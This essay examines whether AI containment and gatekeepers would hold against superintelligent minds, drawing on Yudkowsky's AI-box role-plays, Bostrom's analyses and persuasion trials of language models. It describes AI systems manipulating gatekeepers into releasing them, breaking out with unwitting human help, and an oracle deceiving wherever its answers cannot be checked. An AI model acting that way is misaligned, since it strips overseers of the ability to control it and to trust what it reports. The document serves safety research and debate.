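# Whether Containment and Jailbreaks Would Still Matter for Minds Far More Capable Than Humans

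## What containment, a gatekeeper and a jailbreak are

AI containment means restricting an AI system so that it can affect the world only through channels its keepers allow. It is also called boxing or confinement. The topic page *AI boxing* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, classes it as "capability control", which means limiting what a system can do rather than shaping what it wants. Most of the debate concerns superintelligence, meaning a system far beyond the best humans at nearly every mental task. People have argued since at least 1998 about how much sealing the hardware matters if such a system can talk to a human who can let it out.

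### The basic arrangement

In the simplest form of containment, a developer runs the AI on sealed hardware with no network connection and no machinery to operate. A single text-only channel links the hardware to a gatekeeper, the person, group or machine that talks to the contained system and can release it. Brian Atkins (1998) sketched an early example on the Extropians mailing list, in the thread *Singularity: AI Morality*. In his example, a large company wants its own AI so it can beat its rivals. It keeps the AI in a physically secure room, cut off from the internet and every other computer, and gives the staff who deal with it very strict procedures. Atkins thought this ought to hold, barring "some kind of silly plot device" or a wild discovery in physics.

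There are two reasons to keep the text channel, even though it looks like the weak point. Dan Fabulich (2000), in the thread *Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, wrote that an AI with no means of communication is "a giant space heater", and its owners might as well terminate it. Billy Brown (1998) had told Atkins that without contact, people have no idea what the AI is like. The useful answers and much of the evidence about whether release would be safe therefore come from the AI itself, through the same channel. This is true even of an oracle, a contained AI that may only answer questions.

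The idea of a gatekeeper with sole power to release an AI comes mostly from a role-play. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, published rules for a test in which one person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper over a private chat. The gatekeeper has both the authority and the physical ability to free the AI, and decides without consulting anyone. Yudkowsky granted that a real AI in a building with lax security could persuade a night janitor with a cellphone. He excluded that case because he wanted to test whether talk can persuade someone who has the authority to release the AI and has already resolved not to. A real laboratory would have managers and several people with keys, working in shifts.

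### From "AI jail" to "AI box"

Much of the early argument took place on two mailing lists, Extropians and SL4. Extropians brought together people who expected technology to lift the limits on human lifespan and intelligence. SL4 was named after "shock level 4" on Yudkowsky's scale. Yudkowsky (2000) explained in the thread *How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that a shock level measures which future technologies a person can consider without being shocked, not which ones the person knows about. According to *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, level 4 concerns the implications of a single technology, superhuman intelligence.

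Readers of these lists used "transhuman" for a level of ability, whoever or whatever had it. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length design study, defined it as ability "substantially in advance of that possessed by humans". Weak transhumanity is a gap roughly the size of the one between Einstein and an average person, while strong transhumanity is a gap like the one between a human and a chimpanzee. Superintelligence is a higher level still. Yudkowsky repeated a numerical suggestion whose author he could not recall, which put a transhuman at perhaps three or four times human computing capacity and a superintelligence at a hundred or a thousand times. A claim about what a "transhuman" could talk a guard into therefore means something quite different for weak transhumanity than for strong.

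From here on, a transhuman mind means any mind that thinks faster and better than any human, whether an AI or an enhanced person. (Elsewhere in transhumanist writing, "transhuman" often means only a moderately enhanced human.) Eugene Leitl (2002), in the Extropians thread *Revolting AI*, discussed the containment of risky AI experiments in the same message as human augmentation and uploads, people whose brain processes run on a computer. He wanted experimenters to keep their machines off every network and wipe the components before anyone reused them, and he compared this to the rules for genetic research on dangerous pathogens. He was not seeking absolute security, writing "There is no such animal." He wanted to get through a period of vulnerability until humanity was ready, which to him meant having a million to a billion uploads, preferably off the planet. On this view, containment is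 temporary, and humans will also have changed by the time it ends.

The name for the enclosure changed over the same years. In 1998 Brown and Atkins wrote of "containment", and Brown also used "sandbox", the programmer's term for a walled-off space for running untrusted code. By June 2001 SL4 had a thread headed "Effective(?) AI Jail". A year later Yudkowsky (2002) announced his role-plays to the Extropians list in *AI-Box Experiments*, and "box" eventually became the lasting term. The next day another subscriber, Colin Hales, was still asking about a "jailer" and a "bottle", and Yudkowsky's reply put "box" in quotation marks, for something that might be as large as a sealed laboratory. "Jail" had suggested an inmate with a grievance. Brown had worried that an AI might argue that it was a person whose owners were keeping it as a slave, and he expected the owners to lose the case.

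### Two uses of "jailbreak"

"Jailbreak" originally meant a prisoner's escape, and now also means getting a chatbot to break its rules. NHIMG's *Jailbreak*, a glossary entry on an industry site about machine identities, describes an input that bypasses a language model's safety restrictions, so that the model produces something it would normally refuse. Often the user has reframed the request or obscured its purpose. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, an article on the International AI Safety Report, developers train a model to refuse harmful prompts and may also filter its inputs and outputs.

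In containment, a human gatekeeper guards against an AI's persuasion, while in a jailbreak the chatbot is the guard and a human does the persuading. In both cases, the speaker wants the guard to break a rule and has only words to work with. The two cases become more alike when a company connects the chatbot to tools, because the chatbot then controls access to them. NHIMG notes that a bypass then opens a path to wider misuse, not only to a bad answer.

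Yudkowsky was already describing human minds in the language of computer break-ins in July 2002. Answering a sceptic, he wrote that an AI could "hack into the surrounding humans mentally" even if it respected every digital and physical precaution. Two days later he declined to publish his transcripts, in part because he did not want anyone else to know "the human root password". A root password gives its holder full control of a computer. The phrase expresses a serious hypothesis, though it sounds like a joke, that some input would give control of a person's mind whatever that person had resolved.

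Three words need fixed meanings before the argument can go further:

- A **release** is a gatekeeper's voluntary decision to let the contained system out.
- A **breakout** is the system's leaving its confinement without anyone deciding to release it.
- A **jailbreak** is an input that makes a guard, human or machine, do what it is set not to do without giving it a good reason.

A system can get out through release or breakout. A jailbreak is a way of influencing a guard, and it can lead to a release. A release can also happen without a jailbreak if the system gives the gatekeeper honest and sufficient grounds. A bribe, which Brown listed among the dangers, gives the gatekeeper a motive but not a good reason, because it has no bearing on whether release is safe or worthwhile.

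Yudkowsky's rules help distinguish release from breakout. The player in the AI's role wins only if the gatekeeper really decides to let the AI go. Typing "You are out" in answer to some other question does not count as release. Neither does accepting the blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device or allowing a supposedly input-only internet connection, even though a real AI could obviously use either one to escape. In the vocabulary above, an escape by either means is a breakout with unwitting human help.

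### What "obsolete" and "irrational" can mean

People who call containment obsolete may mean that it cannot work, because a sufficiently capable mind would escape despite its keepers' efforts. Brown held this view about superintelligence. He could not think of an operating system that had never had a serious security problem, and he expected an AI to be better at attacking software than any human hacker. He had also listed ways around a sealed system and its staff in only fifteen minutes, and he asked what something with an IQ of 1,000 would come up with.

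They may instead mean that nobody uses containment, even though it might have worked. A sealed AI can do less for its owner than a connected one, and a developer in a race may decide that precautions take too much time. James Rogers, whose message prompted Fabulich's reply, was more hopeful about the incentives. He thought a constrained AI would still be extraordinarily useful, enough to help pay for moving people a safe distance from Earth before anyone released an unconstrained one.

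Or they may mean that nobody needs containment, because the mind is trustworthy and would do no harm outside. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* was an attempt to design such a mind. Yudkowsky wrote there that it is "conservative", in the engineering sense, to assume that AIs cannot be forcibly constrained. The builder of a toll bridge plans for ten times the expected traffic, most of it in fifteen-ton trucks, without predicting that such traffic will come. Likewise, a designer who assumes that containment will fail has to make the AI safe without it, even if containment would have worked.

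These claims need separate evidence. If companies connect their most capable systems to the internet, they aren't using containment, but that doesn't show whether it would have worked. Containment could also be both unworkable and badly needed, which is the combination that worries people most.

Jailbreaks could also become obsolete, for different reasons. A mind that can break out doesn't need to persuade the gatekeeper. A mind also doesn't need a jailbreak if it can honestly show that it is safe and the gatekeeper listens to evidence. And there might be gatekeepers whom no words can persuade without a good reason, in which case there would be no jailbreak to find.

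The word "irrational" is at least as confusing as "obsolete". A rational gatekeeper updates its beliefs correctly on evidence and releases the system only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. The release threshold is the probability of safety above which this gatekeeper would release the system. People fall short of that standard in two ways, with nearly opposite consequences for containment.

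Some people are irrational in the sense that reasons do not move them. Yudkowsky's rules permit this openly: the gatekeeper may resist with "logic, illogic, simple refusal to be convinced", as long as the conversation continues. A stubborn gatekeeper is one whose refusal does not depend on what the contained system says. (Stubbornness of this kind need not be foolish. Someone might decide quite calmly, before the conversation starts, to ignore whatever the system says in it.)

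People can also be irrational in the sense that they make errors an observer can predict. For example, patients tend to accept an operation more readily when the doctor quotes the chance of surviving it than when the doctor quotes the equivalent chance of dying. A speaker can exploit such errors, whereas indifference to reasons leaves the speaker with one less way to persuade. A gatekeeper can have both traits, ignoring every argument about AI but still being easy to flatter or wear down. The claims that an irrational gatekeeper is safer and that an irrational gatekeeper is easier to manipulate can therefore both be true if they refer to different kinds of irrationality.

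### The two positions

The case against containment is that a mind far more capable than its gatekeeper would find words that make the gatekeeper want to release it. Yudkowsky presented this argument in a short dialogue in 2002. If so, containment fails because of the human, however good the hardware is, and safety has to come from what the mind itself wants.

The reply is that a stubborn gatekeeper does not respond to argument, so better arguments do not help the system get out. Only an extraordinarily effective manipulation, a jailbreak of a human mind, could get such a person to release the system, and greater intelligence does not guarantee that such a manipulation exists.

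## The argument that a far more capable mind would talk its way out

Yudkowsky opened his 2002 announcement of the role-plays with an invented conversation. Person1 proposes to keep an AI in sealed hardware, with one channel to its programmers, until they feel sure that it is safe. Person2 grants that this might work for an AI less intelligent than a human, but says a transhuman one would convince the programmers to let it out, however good the hardware, because "Humans are not secure." When Person1 doesn't see how talk could make anyone release an AI against their will, Person2 replies that the AI would make them want to release it.

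Person1 is unmoved, believing that anyone can always say no and unable to imagine any words, even from a transhuman, that would change that. Person2 then proposes the role-play, which would last at least two hours in a private chat. Person1 would receive $10 if the AI was still inside at the end.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, had already argued from speed alone that confinement is impractical. He was answering Eric Drexler, who thought that people could confine such machines and still use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine themselves as prisoners in their own homes, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Within some years of their own time, he had little doubt, they would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. At that ratio a year of thought takes about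 half a minute of the masters' time. (satchlj, in *satchlj's shortform*, an online post that quotes the passage, wonders whether anyone has had a really new insight into the broad problem since.)

Vinge's prisoners break out by giving their masters advice, which the masters follow without knowing what it will do. Person2 makes the stronger claim that the gatekeeper will know what release means and choose it.

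### Four premises

Most of the reasoning in the dialogue is implicit. Written out, it needs four premises:

1. The gatekeeper is able to release the system.
2. Some sequence of words, sent through the channel in the time available, would lead this particular gatekeeper to release it.
3. A transhuman mind could find those words.
4. The mind would want to get out.

The developer decides whether Premise 1 holds. The role-play rules assume it, but Yudkowsky also listed variants he had no time to run. In one, any member of a committee can free the AI but is authorized to do so only if all the members agree, and the AI can talk to each of them in secret. A developer could go further and give no keys to anyone who talks to the AI, so that it would have to reach the keyholders through other people.

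Premise 4 is plausible for a wide range of minds. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) argues that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and stopping anyone from altering their goals. Both are harder to pursue from inside a sealed box. A benevolent mind might also want to leave, since it could do more good outside, so a gatekeeper can infer little from a mind's wish to leave about whether releasing it is safe.

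Premise 4 would fail for some designs. Bostrom describes an AI that values only "reward tokens", secret strings of numbers that its keepers hand out one at a time. The first token gives it 99% of all the utility it could ever have, the second gives it 99% of what is left, and so on. Suppose that cooperating carries less than a 1% risk of losing the next token, and that trying to escape carries at least a 2% risk of losing everything. If the total utility is 1, cooperating is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801, even if no later token ever arrives. An escape attempt is worth at most 0.98, however much the AI could seize outside, so the AI cooperates. The weakness, as Bostrom sees it, is that the AI may not trust its keepers, who could change their minds or fall ill, and might judge relying on them to be riskier than rebelling.

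The capability gap affects the two remaining premises, both about words, very differently. A more capable mind searches better, so a wider gap makes premise 3 more likely. Speed also helps, up to a point. A mind with the equivalent of years to compose each message can consider far more candidates than a human could. But it gets no more replies from the gatekeeper than a slow mind would, so anything it can learn only from this person's reactions still arrives at human speed.

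Whether any words would move this gatekeeper, as premise 2 claims, depends on the gatekeeper, the channel and the time allowed, not on who is searching for them. Even the most intelligent player imaginable can't beat a careful opponent at noughts and crosses, because there is no winning line to find. Person1 and Person2 disagree mostly about whether there are likewise no words that would move a gatekeeper.

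### What a failure of imagination shows

Person1's main evidence against premise 2 is that no persuasive message comes to mind. The reply, the argument from unknown means, is that the person trying to imagine one is the weaker mind and would probably think of nothing whether or not such a message exists. Yudkowsky refused to say how he had won his role-plays and told readers to "respect the unknown unknowns."

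Yudkowsky later named the underlying idea in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015). He calls an agent uncontainable, relative to some observer, when the observer can't hold all of the agent's possible strategies in mind or predict precisely what it can and can't do. His example is a strong chess program playing a novice, who can't foresee everything the program might do on the board but does know that it won't reach out and knock over the pieces. Uncontainability therefore also depends on the domain. A gatekeeper who can't predict what the AI will say may still know a good deal about what text on a screen can do.

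Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence, illustrates how weak Person1's evidence is. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that some message would work on them, and only a 5% chance that they would think of it if it existed. If they try and fail to think of one, their estimate that such a message exists should fall from 50% to about 49%. If their chance of thinking of it had been 50%, the estimate should fall to 33%.

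The same sum sets a limit on the argument. Coming up with nothing can never raise the estimate. A person who started at 5%, perhaps from long experience of refusing people, is still at just under 5% afterwards. Person2 has shown that Person1's confidence rests on a poor reason, which is worth knowing, but hasn't given any reason to think that a suitable message exists for every person. Nor does it follow that the message would fit the channel. Two hours of typed chat hold a few thousand words. People do abandon their deepest commitments, but often over months and in response to events, and a few thousand words might not be able to do the same work. (An oracle in regular use might have years, of course.)

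One release in Yudkowsky's role-plays shows that one person's imagination was a bad guide to what could persuade them, but it is much weaker evidence about people in general. Yudkowsky's other reason for keeping the transcripts secret was to stop readers from seeing what had worked and deciding that they would have resisted it. The secrecy guards against that mistake, but it also prevents anyone from judging how well the method would work on a different gatekeeper.

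*About the AI box experiment*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the inference that a far more capable mind could control a weaker one. Humans are far more capable than cats, yet no human could take over a cat's mind, least of all through some kind of cat-compatible terminal. This is a good counterexample to the claim that a large gap in capability is enough by itself. It is less reassuring about people, because they are far more open to influence through words. People join armies and give away their savings because of things they have read. Control therefore depends on both the size of the gap and how much the stronger mind can influence the weaker one through the channel between them.

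### "I can always just say no"

Readers of the role-plays kept returning to Person1's other point. In *Shut up and do the impossible*, Yudkowsky collected some of their reactions, including one from a reader who said they could type "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other web pages. The rules require more engagement than that, and any laboratory that wanted useful answers would also have to engage more.

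Nobody disputes that a gatekeeper can say no at every moment. Person2's claim is about what the gatekeeper will want by the end, which Person1 is predicting from how things look at the start. Many people have made the same kind of prediction when they quit smoking, and later smoked a cigarette they could have refused.

The prediction's reliability must depend on the reasons behind the resolve. The gatekeepers in the first two role-plays had said they were firmly committed. Hal Finney, a subscriber to the Extropians list, asked afterwards what they thought would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in at all. He suggested that other people question the gatekeeper in public before a role-play and offer reasons for holding firm. Yudkowsky liked the idea and said he would propose it next time.

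Finney's questions show a drawback of having a reason to keep the AI contained. If a gatekeeper keeps it in because it might be dangerous, the AI can argue that it isn't. It can't do this with a gatekeeper who stubbornly refuses without giving a reason, so for Person2 to be right, the AI would need a jailbreak. Person2 does talk of taking over a human mind, but never explains how that would work.

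### How the mind could know its jailer

Colin Hales thought the scenario was incoherent, because a mind capable of arguing its way out "would never be in the bottle in the first place." To win the argument, the AI would have to understand its jailer's beliefs and experience, and Hales doubted that anything could learn so much inside a box. He compared it to learning the piano by correspondence with no keyboard, fingers or ears, and without ever having heard a piano. If someone loaded the understanding in ready-made, he argued, the AI in the box would be a copy of one that had already lived outside, and the original would be free.

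Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but he expected that some people would still propose a larger box, such as a sealed laboratory, or would train the AI with exposure to the outside and box it afterwards. Hales still objected, "The AI is out already and letting it out is meaningless." He also worried that an AI that starts life in isolation will learn the lessons of isolation, which he called a recipe for building one worth fearing. He preferred to have it learn kindness in the open from the first day.

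Hales conflates knowing about the world with being able to act in it. A convict who grew up outside prison knows a great deal about people but is still confined. Bostrom proposes separating the two in an oracle that works only from preloaded information, such as a stored snapshot of the internet. It could read what people have written about themselves without ever having been online.

Bostrom also doubts that restricting a superintelligence's data would keep it ignorant. He imagines one given only data on peptide chemistry. From what the data include and leave out, it might infer the state of human science, the instruments chemists use, and something about the brains and societies that produced them. It could also study its own source code for traces of the people who designed it. Its keepers would have trouble estimating how much they had revealed.

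Part of the objection still holds. Understanding people in general is different from knowing one gatekeeper, and some skills do seem to require hands-on practice. Even a boxed mind that has read every book on persuasion will have had very few attempts at persuading its gatekeeper, and a failed attempt may put that person on guard.

### Why prisoners mostly stay in

Human prisoners are a natural test case, because they have a motive to talk their way out and many have years to try. In Byzantine Laser's thread *The AI Box Experiment*, on the forum of the science-fiction game Eclipse Phase, a user called Arenamontanus passed on a colleague's point that many prisoners presumably argue for their release, yet very few get free that way. His explanation was that a prisoner faces a whole system, in which jailers risk punishment for disloyalty and other people check their decisions.

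Byzantine Laser explained how layers of guards make an escape less likely. A cell-block guard who has come to sympathise with a prisoner still has to get that prisoner past a guard at the front door who has no such sympathy, and knowing this makes the first guard less likely to try. For an AI, the equivalent would be to put people who have little or no contact with it in charge of the computing infrastructure, especially its links to the outside world. Another user, Decivre, pointed out that psychologists talk to prisoners all the time without ever holding the keys to the cells.

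The comparison with prisons may not hold across a large capability gap. Prisoners are about as clever as their guards, so their record shows only that human-level persuasion rarely gets anyone out of a well-run jail. A prison service can also tolerate a few failures. People do escape, as Arenamontanus acknowledged, and the police search for them. If a hostile superintelligence were released, there might be no second chance to contain it.

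The layers should hold up better than the individual guards, because the AI can't directly persuade people who never receive its messages. Suppose three keyholders must all agree, and the AI has an even chance of persuading each one. If their weaknesses are unrelated, its chance of persuading all three is one in eight. If they share a weakness, so that whatever persuades one persuades the others, the chance is still one in two. A very capable mind would look for a shared weakness, and it could get the first person it persuaded to help persuade the rest. Keeping the keyholders out of the conversation therefore makes the AI's task harder, but nobody knows how to measure by how much. Arenamontanus thought this might be the big problem, because without a proof of security against a superintelligence, its keepers would never find out whether they were being paranoid, prudent or merely wasteful.

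### Manipulation by an oracle

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed how to control an oracle in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2011). A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, treats social manipulation as the oracle's most dangerous tool. It likens the oracle to a committee of extremely smart and convincing people who work together perfectly at high speed. The comparison is meant almost literally, since developers could copy an AI, train the copies in different skills, save each one when it was performing especially well, and network them together.

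The paper then argues that most people who imagine themselves as the oracle can think of three or four plausible ways to persuade, trick or trap their way out, and that the oracle would think of those and better ones. This is a fair argument for premise 3 but a weaker one for premise 2, because a plan that seems plausible to the person making it may not work on its target. More worrying, the oracle could credibly offer a world without poverty, war or disease, so a gatekeeper's altruism would be no defence. The paper also predicts that the oracle would exploit rivalries and institutional weaknesses better than any human could, which would threaten the organisation that keeps prisoners in.

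One precaution against persuasion is to let the oracle answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Spelling one character from an alphabet of 26 letters and a space takes three such answers, so a plea of a thousand characters would take three thousand, and the gatekeeper would have to cooperate in decoding it. But the oracle could still use the content of its answers to steer what people believe and build. Bostrom is similarly guarded about text-only channels. They exclude emotive sound and images, but books move people without either, even though they are not interactive.

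The keepers can also check the oracle's answers. If they ask only questions they could eventually answer themselves, they can test a random thousand of the answers and get a good estimate of the oracle's honesty. They have to choose the sample after it has answered, so that it can't tell which answers will be tested. But Bostrom notes that a dishonest oracle may tell the truth whenever it believes people could check, and deceive them only where they can't. The questions people can't check may well be the ones that made a superintelligence worth consulting.

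*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that giving up on boxing an oracle would be too extreme, even if the oracle will probably talk its way out. A good physical box is still an achievement because it leaves social manipulation as the main way out. An oracle's task is also easier to specify than that of an AI acting freely in the world. Groups with violently opposed values would want very different things from a free-acting AI, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately.

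### Containment as a supplement

Bostrom reached much the same position in his book. He called limiting what a superintelligence can do "a temporary and auxiliary measure" at best. Unless people plan to contain it forever, he argued, they will have to give it goals they can live with, a task usually called alignment.

Bostrom argues against relying on the box in almost the same words as Person2: "Human beings are not secure systems." In an endnote he cites the role-plays, in which a human playing the AI won release in three of five attempts, and adds that whatever a human can do, a superintelligence can do too. That inference is sound for the three gatekeepers who gave in, since some words evidently worked on them, but it doesn't cover the two who held out. He concedes that real gatekeepers might be more strongly motivated, but replies that a superintelligence might still succeed where a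 human would fail.

Bostrom sees some value in containment. He considers physical confinement easy to implement, compatible with most other methods and unlikely to cause a disaster that would not otherwise have happened. Its main drawbacks are that it makes the AI less useful and may make its keepers complacent. His rule against complacency is that someone who has been certain N times that a system was now safe, and wrong every time, should next time put the probability that it is safe at no more than 1/(N + 1). After three such mistakes, the limit is one in four. He also advises designing each safeguard as if it were the only one, because flawed safeguards can fail together, just as water still runs out of a leaky bucket inside another leaky bucket.

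*Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on this part of Bostrom's book, raises the possibility that even if no gatekeeper ever gave in, boxing a superintelligence might only buy time until someone less careful builds an unboxed one. The notes add that this could be too pessimistic, because a controlled AI might be nearly as useful as a free one, or might help people reach a more stable situation. They also quote the reviewer Brian Clegg, who thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to cutting the power, if necessary by shutting down the power station. A power switch is valuable against a breakout, but it is as vulnerable to persuasion as the lock, because someone has to want to use it.

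*Option control*, an essay on the EA Forum, gives containment somewhat more weight and argues that limiting what a superintelligence can do remains very important to study, even if its safety also depends partly on what it wants.

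## What role-plays and persuasion experiments have measured

Nobody has observed a superintelligence trying to persuade a human gatekeeper to let it out, so the evidence on whether it could succeed is indirect. Some of it comes from role-plays in which people played the AI and the gatekeeper over text chat. The rest comes from controlled trials in which AI systems tried to change people's opinions, answers or spending.

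### Yudkowsky's five runs

Yudkowsky's written rules for the two-hour private chat give one gatekeeper sole power over release. Within the game, the person playing the AI may promise anything, and may lie and manipulate without ethical limits. They may not make real-world offers or threats, such as promising the other player $100. Afterwards, neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree.

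Some of the rules help the AI a good deal. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI's player can announce one, and it exists within the game. If the gatekeeper then tests the cure or inspects the AI's source code, the AI's player makes up the result, whereas a real laboratory could have someone else test the cure. Still, the gatekeeper can always reply that the result makes no difference.

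Yudkowsky played the AI in both of the 2002 runs. Nathan Russell was the gatekeeper in March and would have received $10 for keeping the AI in. David McFadzean was the gatekeeper in July and would have received $20. Both let the AI out. The players had agreed in advance only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote the other rules after the second run, and says he had voluntarily followed the ones for the AI player both times.

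Yudkowsky then did three more runs for far more money, after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He first checked that they could afford to lose it. They seemed to him curious rather than convinced that even a transhuman AI would fail. He won the first of these runs and lost the next two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

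The first two gatekeepers gave up $10 or $20 by releasing the AI, while the later ones stood to lose thousands. That difference is the obvious explanation for the change and may be the right one, but five runs are too few to show it. If three releases and two refusals came in random order, the first two runs would both be releases 30% of the time.

### Other players' runs

In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported winning twice in 2013, first by holding out as the gatekeeper and then, as the AI, by getting a gatekeeper called SoundLogic to agree to a release. Tuxedage had lost a game that January and reported two more losses in September. Most of these games are checked less than the SoundLogic game, for which a forum user read the logs and confirmed that both players had followed the rules.

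Asked later whether the decision to release the AI still seemed right, SoundLogic answered, "After a fair bit of thought, I don't", and described going through a sort of phase of wanting to let it out. A release that the gatekeeper disowns after some reflection looks more like the result of a jailbreak than of a sound argument, although people do also come to regret decisions they made for good reasons.

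Tuxedage thought that gatekeepers should win by default and that wins by the AI player were exceptions among a great many games. At the time, Tuxedage knew of only three people who had won as the AI, including Yudkowsky and Tuxedage, and added the third in a correction.

In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch describes a later game that ended in release. Datawitch had thought it impossible to lose to a human of roughly equal ability, but gave in to a housemate called Ra after about four hours. They played for no money and hadn't registered the game publicly beforehand. In the comments, other people said they had won easily as gatekeepers. One of them wondered about publication bias, since a gatekeeper who wins as expected has little reason to write a post about it. Another offered to stake $10,000 against $1,000 on holding out against any human player, and predicted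 that nobody would accept. At those odds, anyone with more than a one-in-eleven chance of winning release would profit on average by accepting.

A gatekeeper can also win under Yudkowsky's rules when it would be hard to call the AI contained in any real case. In *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI never got out, so the gatekeeper won. By the end, though, the AI had access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and round-the-clock video from people's phones, and nanobots were loose in the atmosphere.

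### How much five runs can show

Suppose that each of Yudkowsky's five gatekeepers had the same unknown probability *p* of releasing the AI, and that the runs were independent. Suppose also that, before the first run, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely (a uniform prior). After three releases and two refusals, the probability density of *p* is proportional to

*p*³(1 − *p*)²

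This is a Beta distribution with parameters 4 and 3. Its mean is 4/7, or about 0.57, and its central 95% interval is roughly 0.22 to 0.88. After five runs, the share of gatekeepers who give in could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about one in five to almost nine in ten.

With so little data, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. A sceptic might begin with a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19, which has a mean of 5%. The same five runs would raise the mean to 4/25, or 16%. That's a large change, but the sceptic would still expect most gatekeepers to hold out.

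Even this calculation relies on a doubtful assumption, that the gatekeepers were a fair sample of the people a laboratory would employ. Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only with people who advocated boxing a transhuman AI and said they couldn't imagine how one would persuade them, though he evidently relaxed it for the three paid runs. The policy makes sense as a test of those people's confidence, but it may select gatekeepers who are unusually bad at noticing how persuasion works on them. Unlike most security guards, his opponents also knew the arguments about superintelligence and took them seriously.

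Unpublished runs are a much bigger problem for estimates that include other people's games than for Yudkowsky's own record, since he reported his losses. If there were 20 further unpublished runs in which the gatekeeper refused to release the AI, including them would lower the mean from 57% to 4/27, or 15%.

Critics of Datawitch's post pointed out that a gatekeeper in a game knows nothing dangerous will get out. One suspected that some gatekeepers give in because they want other people to take AI safety more seriously. Datawitch granted that the stakes are lower, but replied that the gatekeeper's job is also much easier, because it lasts a couple of hours rather than full-time and the opponent isn't superintelligent. Datawitch argued that if people playing the AI can win at all under those handicaps, that is at least weak evidence that a superintelligence could.

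The two readings can both be right because they bear on different claims. A single honest release refutes the claim that no one determined to refuse could be persuaded, but it is poor evidence of how often a guard would give in when a release might kill people. The low stakes also weaken the AI player's position, since a human player has no real cure for cancer to offer and a superintelligence might.

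Secrecy makes it hard to know which releases were honest. One commenter suggested that a trusted third party could read the log and publicly answer a few questions, such as whether anyone had paid a bribe. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence."

### AI against human persuaders

Controlled trials avoid most of these problems because they have random assignment, large samples and published results. However, the outcomes they measure are less like a decision to release an AI from containment.

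*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled early studies comparing AI and human persuaders and found no significant overall difference. The estimated difference was 0.02 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread. Results varied a lot with the model, the subject and the design of the conversation, though the number of studies was small.

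Many human persuaders in earlier experiments had little reason to try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders for success. They recruited 1,242 people, most of whom took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. The others chatted with either a paid human or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and this partner argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers chose the answer their partner argued for 67.5% of the time when the partner was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human.

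Those percentages overstate how much people were persuaded, because anyone who already knows the answer will agree with a truthful partner. The effect on accuracy is easier to interpret. People got 70.2% of the questions right when working alone, 62.4% when a human argued for the wrong answer, and 55.1% when Claude did. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders from the first study, though it was better at misleading people.

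A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with much stronger human persuaders, in four trials that tested persuasion on 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policy issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation. Compared with a chat about something non-political, the debaters moved participants 8.3 points on average, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. Professional canvassers did no better than the debaters, moving participants 5.9 points less than the AI did.

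The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the AI's average.

AI systems that nobody would call transhuman are already better than expert humans at changing opinions by text. So when a human playing the AI in a role-play fails to persuade someone to release it, that is weak evidence about what even existing systems could do, let alone a superintelligence.

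### What makes AI more persuasive

The AI's lead over the debaters seems to depend on how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and began almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the number of claims closely predicted persuasion for both humans and machines.

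Limiting the length and frequency of a contained AI's messages may remove some of its persuasive advantage, and the limit is easy to enforce. But the slowed-down AI in the experiment was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, and a mind that understood people far better might not need as many words to persuade them.

An earlier and much larger set of trials with the same first author looked directly at what increases persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK, covering 707 political issues. Larger models persuaded people more, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computation used to train them. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size, but had received different later training, were 3.5 points apart. Tailoring the conversation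 to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy tested.

They also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed. The newer models in the debater trials moved people by about 13 points, so there is no sign so far of persuasion rising sharply as models improve. This is only a rough comparison, because the two sets of trials used different issues and designs. Extending the curve to a transhuman mind would be rash, because training computation is a crude stand-in for ability and a much more capable mind might persuade people by means that no tested model uses.

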